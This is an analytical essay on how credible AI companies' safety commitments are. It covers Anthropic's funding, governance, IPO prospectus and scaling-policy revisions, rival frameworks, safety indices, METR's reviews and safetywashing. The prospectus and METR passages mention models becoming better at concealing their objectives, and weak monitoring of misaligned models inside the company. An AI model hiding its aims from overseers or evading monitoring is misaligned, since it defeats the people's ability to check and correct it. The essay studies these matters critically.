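Some early backers believed they had funded a laboratory that would not push AI forward. Moskovitz wrote in a public comment, which has since disappeared, that he understood this to be Anthropic's policy. Gwern Branwen, a widely read writer on AI, recalled understanding from a long conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to move first. Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who also invested, reportedly had the same impression.

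Three people are unlikely to have imagined the same policy independently, but none is known to have it in writing. Anthropic's public statements were softer. In an early interview, one of its founders said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other labs' models. In March 2023 the company said that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for safety research, and begun to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

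A month later TechCrunch published parts of an Anthropic pitch deck. The company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, partly to build a model ten times as capable as any then available. It expected such models to automate large parts of the economy. Anthropic told investors that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

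The deck doesn't strictly contradict what Branwen remembered, because a company can train the best model without releasing it. But it earns nothing from a model it never sells, and people who invest billions expect earnings. The deck's forecast of a lead that nobody could close also gave Anthropic a strong reason not to come second, since a laboratory that waited for its rivals in 2025 might never catch up. Venture investors heard that forecast, while worried philanthropists seem to have heard about restraint.

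In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Critics complained that its leaders had never announced a change of policy. At a social event, one critic told several employees about Moskovitz's belief that Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier. They answered that staying behind might have been the company's strategy in practice a couple of years earlier, but had never been an explicit commitment. If that is accurate, an investor with years of experience in AI safety had mistaken the company's strategy for a promise.

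Amodei may have explained himself badly, or changed his mind after ChatGPT transformed the market. Either would be compatible with sincere concern. He may also have chosen words that reassured his listeners without binding him, which would be instrumental use, though even that wouldn't show that he thought AI was safe. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The investors bear some responsibility too, because they should have put a condition that mattered so much to them in a contract, where breaking it would have had consequences for Anthropic. Some observers thought it naive to expect any company with billions of dollars of investors' money to keep such a promise.

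As it raised larger sums, Anthropic turned to investors with other interests. Amazon committed $4 billion in 2023 and doubled that a year later. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states, although he had argued that democracies must not let authoritarian governments overpower them with AI. He expected accusations of hypocrisy. He also admitted that investors who might pay for future rounds gain "some soft power". He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to their demands, and to hold firm if they made any. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September. Amodei's openness with his staff about the pressure counts in favour of his honesty, but he accepted that pressure because staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money.

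### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, more than six times its reported valuation in the first round. The founders had told investors to expect years of research before any product.

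These sums are weaker evidence that investors will pay for safety than they seem, even though no other frontier laboratory has made safety so central to its pitch. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in mid-2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. She had no product either, and she did not build her pitch around catastrophe. Investors were evidently willing to pay billions for part of whatever well-known people from OpenAI built next. They put a higher price on Sutskever's company, but he was also the more celebrated scientist. Meta tried to buy his company in 2025 and, when he refused, hired his co-founder Daniel Gross, presumably for reasons other than safety.

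The founders can also drop their single-product plan at any time. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that he saw merit in releasing powerful AI earlier, so that people could see it and adjust. A researcher could easily hold that view sincerely, but it would also please an investor tired of waiting for revenue.

### How OpenAI's structure gave way

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered their legal structures as proof that profit will not decide everything. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a subsidiary to raise money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI also advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it put its mission ahead of their returns.

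The profit cap would not limit anyone's returns until the company had become enormously valuable. The nonprofit's control of the board was a stronger restriction, and in November 2023 the directors used it to dismiss Altman. They had the legal right to do so, but they could not hold the company together without him, as more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of those employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days.

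Investors then tied their funding to a change in OpenAI's structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to provide up to $40 billion, but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation and removing the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, but only after OpenAI accepted conditions. One was that the directors would consider the mission and not shareholders' profits when deciding questions of safety.

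These conditions are firmer than a company's own promises because public officials can enforce them, but they may not last. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it has trouble selling shares at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the advantage using Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He said the offer was so high that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, while directors of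 a public benefit corporation could have weighed that objection.

The law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to be cautious but rarely forces them to be. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, so a member of the public who fears an AI catastrophe can't. A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI had quietly done so by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

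Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose the directors on its seven-seat board.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| One | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |
| Three | Shareholders, among whom the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes |

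If the trustees wanted to dismiss a chief executive who had broken a safety promise, they could count on the three directors they choose by themselves. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee whose consent the trust needs to appoint or remove the seventh director. If that director sided with the three whom the founders elect, the trust would lose four to three. The founders also need the trust's agreement to choose the seventh director, so each side can block the other, and a deadlock leaves the existing managers in charge. Gadinis adds that the trust has no say in everyday decisions.

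The trust is more independent of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and need only notify the board's committee. But one of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. Before the sale, the trust had also left one of its four board seats empty, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the chief executive could break any resulting tie.

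Outsiders can't fully determine how the trust could be dismantled. Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that large enough shareholder majorities could change it without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look more like a good general governance body than one focused on AI safety, which matters because the trust would gain power if enough founders left.

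The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra voting power, which would help insulate them from outside shareholders. Founders would need such protection whether they wanted to act cautiously or simply to keep control. Mark Zuckerberg, who has not warned of extinction, has long held a majority of the votes at Meta.

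If Anthropic later weakens a safety measure and its leaders say that shareholders demanded it, outsiders can reply that the founders held a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not have outvoted them. The founders might still fear a falling share price or the loss of staff.

### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. At the end of the first trading day, 5% of the company was worth about $88 billion. Anthropic also matches donations, which added $2.0 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a $567 million loss. Few companies choose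 to look less profitable just before a share sale, but the matching programme also helps Anthropic attract staff who want to donate.

The pledges are decent evidence that the founders don't mainly want money for themselves. They are weaker evidence of how the founders will behave when caution is expensive. Suppose a founder holds $20 billion of shares and intends to give away 80%. If a pause in development halves the share price, she loses $2 billion of her own money, but the causes she supports lose $8 billion. If she believes her donations will save many lives, she may resist the pause more strongly to protect those donations than she would to protect her own wealth.

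She can also delay or reconsider a gift she has not yet made. A completed transfer to an independent charity would be a sunk cost. Outsiders will be able to count such transfers in the coming years.

### Reading the prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Nolan quotes, and said that its models were doing a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its makers didn't intend, could undermine the work it does. Anthropic said its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

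The State of AI argues that the statements in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more weight than the company's earlier ones. For five years Anthropic had little to lose by discussing extinction, and could even gain from it, but it is legally liable for what it tells potential investors in a prospectus.

But that liability falls mostly on companies that say too little. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important, so even a lawyer who thought Amodei's public estimates of the danger were absurd would have wanted the prospectus to include a warning. If 99% of sincere companies with such a public record would include the warning, and 97% of insincere ones would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, which makes the warning very weak evidence of sincerity.

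In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor asked in September how the lawyers would handle "a doozy of a risk factor". According to Mowshowitz, they covered it briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem.

Anthropic was more specific in an amended filing a week later, writing that "we may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reported. Readers can check such a forecast against what happens, but those who fear self-improving AI will take it as a warning and those who want growth as good news. Mowshowitz found that using AI to build better AI was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

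Anthropic also presented its safety views as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's concern that these views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". This supports the company's claim that its stance has drawbacks, though here too the lawyers had reason to list anything that might go wrong.

The prospectus does little to bind Anthropic to caution. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Its obligations to suppliers are much stricter. It had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner puts the amount due within twelve months of September 30 at $70.7 billion. Anthropic would still owe rent on its data centres if it stopped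 training models, so these contracts make a pause more expensive.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) finds little in the filing about dangers to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus, addressed to the public. The imbalance is poor evidence about Anthropic, because the existing form is meant to inform people who buy shares. But it is a good reason not to treat the filing as a full account of the company's concerns.

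### Officials who asked for an explanation

In mid-October Mark Levine, the comptroller of New York City, asked Anthropic to pause the sale until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reported that he cited Amodei's own grave worries about models that might become uncontrollable. Levine, who oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). On November 2 he repeated his warning and objected to weakened shareholder rights, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

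Just before Anthropic set its share price, officials from five Democratic-led states pressed it to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plan to go public. They also asked it to be more transparent, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026).

These officials used Anthropic's warnings as an argument against buying its shares, so the warnings did the company some harm, though apparently not much. New York City had less than $10 million invested in the company, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, and the sale went ahead five weeks after Levine's letter.

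Anthropic could probably have afforded to wait before listing. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand, well above the $70.7 billion due over the following year. But it had other reasons to hurry, including its much larger long-term commitments and the prospect that OpenAI would list too. It had also responded to safety concerns by announcing on October 15 that the evaluators at METR would receive the same access as employees. Its decision to go ahead is therefore only mild evidence that it cared more about the money than about the officials' questions.

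### What the investors paid for

The public bought about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and seven companies bought another $26 billion privately. Including the extra shares the banks had the right to buy, the total was nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of that. On the second day of trading, the price fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91.

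Anthropic's sales growth can account for most of the rise in its valuation over the previous year. The table compares the company's valuation with four times its revenue in a recent quarter.

| Date of valuation | Valuation | Quarterly revenue × 4 | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5.5 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46.2 billion | 21 |
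| First trading day, November 2026 | $1.76 trillion | $67.8 billion | 26 |

Anthropic's valuation rose almost tenfold in fourteen months, but its revenue rose twelvefold. If investors had come to pay more for the safety brand, the ratio of valuation to revenue in the last column should have risen, unless something else, such as slower expected growth, pushed it down. The brand may also have produced some of the revenue by attracting careful corporate customers. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe inflated the share price independently of sales.

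Investors may have paid less for Anthropic's shares because of its mission. Axios suggested in June that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* predicted something similar about its complicated governance. Nobody can observe what price the same company would have commanded without that status and governance. Ordinary shareholders also gave up influence for reasons unrelated to safety, as they do at other founder-controlled companies.

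The seven private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so part of the money they invested may return to them as orders. The buyers' shares carry no vote on general matters. Whatever the buyers think of AI's dangers, they had a commercial reason to want Anthropic to buy more computing power.

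The conditions in investors' contracts are better evidence of what they wanted than their statements about the mission. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. SoftBank made half of its investment conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. According to Amodei, Microsoft obtained the power to block the merger that OpenAI's charter promised for safety reasons. The clearest known case of a funder bargaining for safety is Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, which came with a $30 million grant. Most such contracts are private and some may contain safety conditions, though a company that advertises its caution would have had good reason to publicise them.

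## Safety promises followed over time

Investors usually put their specific demands of AI developers in contracts. The developers' best-known safety promises are not in contracts, but the companies published them with dates and conditions, so outsiders can compare old and new versions and see whether a company did what it promised. This takes years, and works only for promises specific enough to check.

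### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a stricter level for any model that reached a specified dangerous capability, such as real help with making biological weapons. In the central commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

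The promise depended almost entirely on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, whatever competitors did. Anthropic kept an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened the world. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

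Anthropic also relaxed some of its testing rules in 2024. It had a sensible reason for each change, but the changes made its safety policy easier to satisfy. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval made teams test often rather than well. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had been a trigger for stricter safeguards, but became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

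The policy placed a burden on Anthropic in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone make a weapon. It switched on the third level of safeguards, including programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Anthropic kept its promise, but eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard for that level, dropping a requirement to protect against theft by some insiders that it would have struggled to meet.

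Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," referring to the industry recommendations. An appendix sets out the conditions under which it will still delay, which apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these at the time as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

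| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it has a strong argument that the danger is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
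| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless an exception applies | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic considered the situation in the bottom row likely enough to prepare for. The other two commitments apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it judges that evidence itself. It has made no promise for cases where it can't tell how careful a rival is.

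By July, Anthropic had added a sentence to the appendix of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in version 3.4, saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company can consider a pause, decide against it and still have done what it said. Other changes in that version are easier to check, and some strengthen the policy while others weaken it. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve outside reviewers and can demand a review. But Anthropic no longer promises to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest.

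When Anthropic gave up the pause, it introduced risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Every three to six months, it publishes a report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are. It also grades its own progress on the goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments".

### The company's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation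 RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Competition was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

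The difficulty of measurement is the most convincing reason for dropping the promise to pause, because Anthropic learned about it by trying. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise, since the company says it applied the safeguards anyway whenever a result was unclear. Competition is a weaker excuse. Anthropic already had serious rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause regardless of them was valuable because a pause would let them get ahead.

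Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. They are angry partly because employees who denied that Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier had told them that the scaling policy was a real commitment. One critic recalls hearing more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Defenders answer, correctly, that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a company that lets its staff describe a revisable plan as binding gets the trust that a binding promise would earn while staying free to change the plan.

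Dario Amodei defended the change in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thought the new policy was necessary for flexibility. In Quek's classification of costly signals, a promise that ties the sender's hands is believable because it removes flexibility. Amodei may be right that Anthropic needs flexibility, but that flexibility gives outsiders less reason to rely on the policy.

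### What the rivals promised

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company said it would rate each model's danger, with safeguards in place, as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models rated medium or lower, and stop developing any rated critical. In April 2025 it rewrote the framework and added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

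Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The laboratory said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model approached a critical capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

Both companies wrote their exceptions into the text before they were known to need them. This makes them less likely to break a promise than Anthropic was, but it also means they promised less. Mistral, a French developer, has published no framework and so has no such promise to break. A reader who counted only broken promises would therefore favor companies like Mistral over those that made commitments and broke some of them.

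Promises that depend on competitors are also weak because developers can keep them without doing anything. If three developers each promise to pause if the other two pause, they all keep their word even if nobody does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes this problem in recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind. All three have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to go first or defined what would trigger the pause or end it.

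### Insincerity or changed circumstances

A company that breaks a promise may never have meant it, may have changed its mind, or may have run into something it could not foresee. The order of events helps to tell these apart. An excuse is more believable if the problem arose after the promise and was outside the company's control. OpenAI, for example, has not cited any outside event that stopped it from giving its Superalignment team the promised 20% of its compute. Anthropic can cite governments' failure to act, which was partly outside its control, but not the existence of rivals, since it already had rivals when it made its promise.

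The way a company backs away from a safety promise is also evidence about its motives. Anthropic could have kept the wording of its policy and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It wrote that it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. An insincere company would have found the option attractive, since few outsiders would have noticed. Anthropic's decision to weaken the policy openly therefore counts somewhat in its favour.

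The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model had triggered a pause, so nobody will find out whether the company would have paused. A sincere company that no longer expected to keep a promise would want to correct it before anyone relied on it further, but an insincere company would also withdraw it early, to avoid the expense of keeping it.

Suppose that 60% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would drop a promise to pause under such competitive pressure. If a company starts with a 50% probability of being sincere, dropping the promise lowers that to 40% (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds), while keeping it raises it to 80% (a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4). On these invented but plausible numbers, Anthropic's rewrite is mild evidence against its sincerity. The rewrite's main effect was to remove a promise that could have produced much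 stronger evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

### Scoring many promises at once

A researcher who studies only one promise can pick one that suits their argument. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by scoring 16 companies on the same eight commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made these commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine others joined later. The commitments included outside testing of models, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model). The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item.

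Wang and colleagues found that the 16 companies they scored averaged 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep their security details private, because publishing them could help a thief, so some of the 11 may protect their weights well. A score can change a great deal depending on how missing evidence is counted. Suppose a company made ten commitments, and public evidence shows that it kept five and broke one, but nothing is known about the other four.

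| How the scorer treats silence | Score |
|---|---|
| As a broken commitment | 50% |
| As half a point | 70% |
| Leaves it out | 83% |

Counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish and stops them from raising their scores by hiding bad news. But the score then measures disclosure as much as conduct, which favours companies with large policy and communications teams. The score also depends on which commitments are included. OpenAI's compute promise was not among the eight, so breaking it did not affect the 83%.

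The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader index. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

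| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety covers the companies' plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It is the area closest to catastrophic risk, yet it makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If it made up half, Anthropic would still lead, but its score, calculated from the published letter grades, would be about 2.05, a C. OpenAI's would be about 1.78.

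The three companies at the top of the table speak most about catastrophe, or at least signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Mistral, whose leaders play down the danger, is at the bottom. Talk and conduct therefore go together to some extent, though xAI, whose founder often warns of disaster, got an F. Part of the connection comes from the scoring, because the institute gives credit for acknowledging extreme risks in public. It also gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organised.

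The reviewers also criticised the leaders. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true.

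### An outsider who sees unpublished material

The evaluators at METR can check some of what Anthropic reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's first risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

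On October 20 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It covers the next report's section on whether models with aims of their own could do serious harm inside the company, and the reviewers worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

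A scorer who counts only public evidence would have missed this and rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly. Wang and colleagues' method probably gave too low a rating on model weights.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, and did neither. This is fair evidence of good faith, because the review was embarrassing and appeared six days before the company's prospectus. But a right of veto makes every favourable review weaker evidence, since readers can't know which unfavourable ones a company has stopped.

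The terms have since improved. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Anthropic kept this promise within weeks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff such access, along with computers and office space, and that it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

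A developer that allows an outside assessment can still remove confidential information from it. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect secrets that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and METR was allowed to list what was missing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

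The same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, less than five months passed between Anthropic giving up its promise to pause and its models reaching a level at which it had meant to become more careful.

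Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR's reviews so far have been too critical to suggest that friendship decides its conclusions. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise but can't make Anthropic keep it.

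### Safety work that mainly measures ability

A company can also keep a promise to invest in safety by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Critics call this safetywashing. To detect one form of it, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) simply because they are more capable in general.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chatbots on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those tests along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely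 the two rankings agreed.

They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties, where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's capability and safety ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high measures little that a capability test does not.

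| Benchmark or comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, a test of how well answers suit human preferences | 78.7% with capability |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 62.1% with capability |
| Average between the capability tests themselves | 67.5% |
| Level below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low | 40% |

Developers had presented both benchmarks as measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench scores turned out to correlate more closely with general ability than ordinary ability tests correlate with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its "alignment" score rise, and report progress on safety. It could do so without intending to mislead anyone, because its engineers may sincerely regard pleasing users as safety work.

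Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful, because the test could also be unrelated to danger. A high correlation doesn't prove that the work is worthless, either. Still, outsiders can ask a company whether its new model is safer than its greater ability would predict. Ren and several of the same colleagues applied this lesson in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether pressure makes a model contradict the answers it otherwise gives. More capable models scored higher on accuracy but were not more honest.

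Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, co-wrote the paper. He has an interest in showing that companies exaggerate their safety work, but other researchers can repeat the calculation with public scores.

### Making false statements expensive

Promises and safety claims are weak evidence if nobody can punish a false one. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, changes this for the largest developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage it, or whether they comply with their framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

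When Anthropic went public, it was earning about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. A lawsuit could do more damage by exposing internal documents and provoking a reaction from customers and staff. Shareholders in listed companies can also sue over false statements that affected the share price. Courts tend to dismiss such suits when the statement was vague, so a company takes little legal risk by calling itself "responsible" and much more by stating that it ran a particular test.

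No penalty under SB 53 has been widely reported. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can benefit from ambiguous wording.

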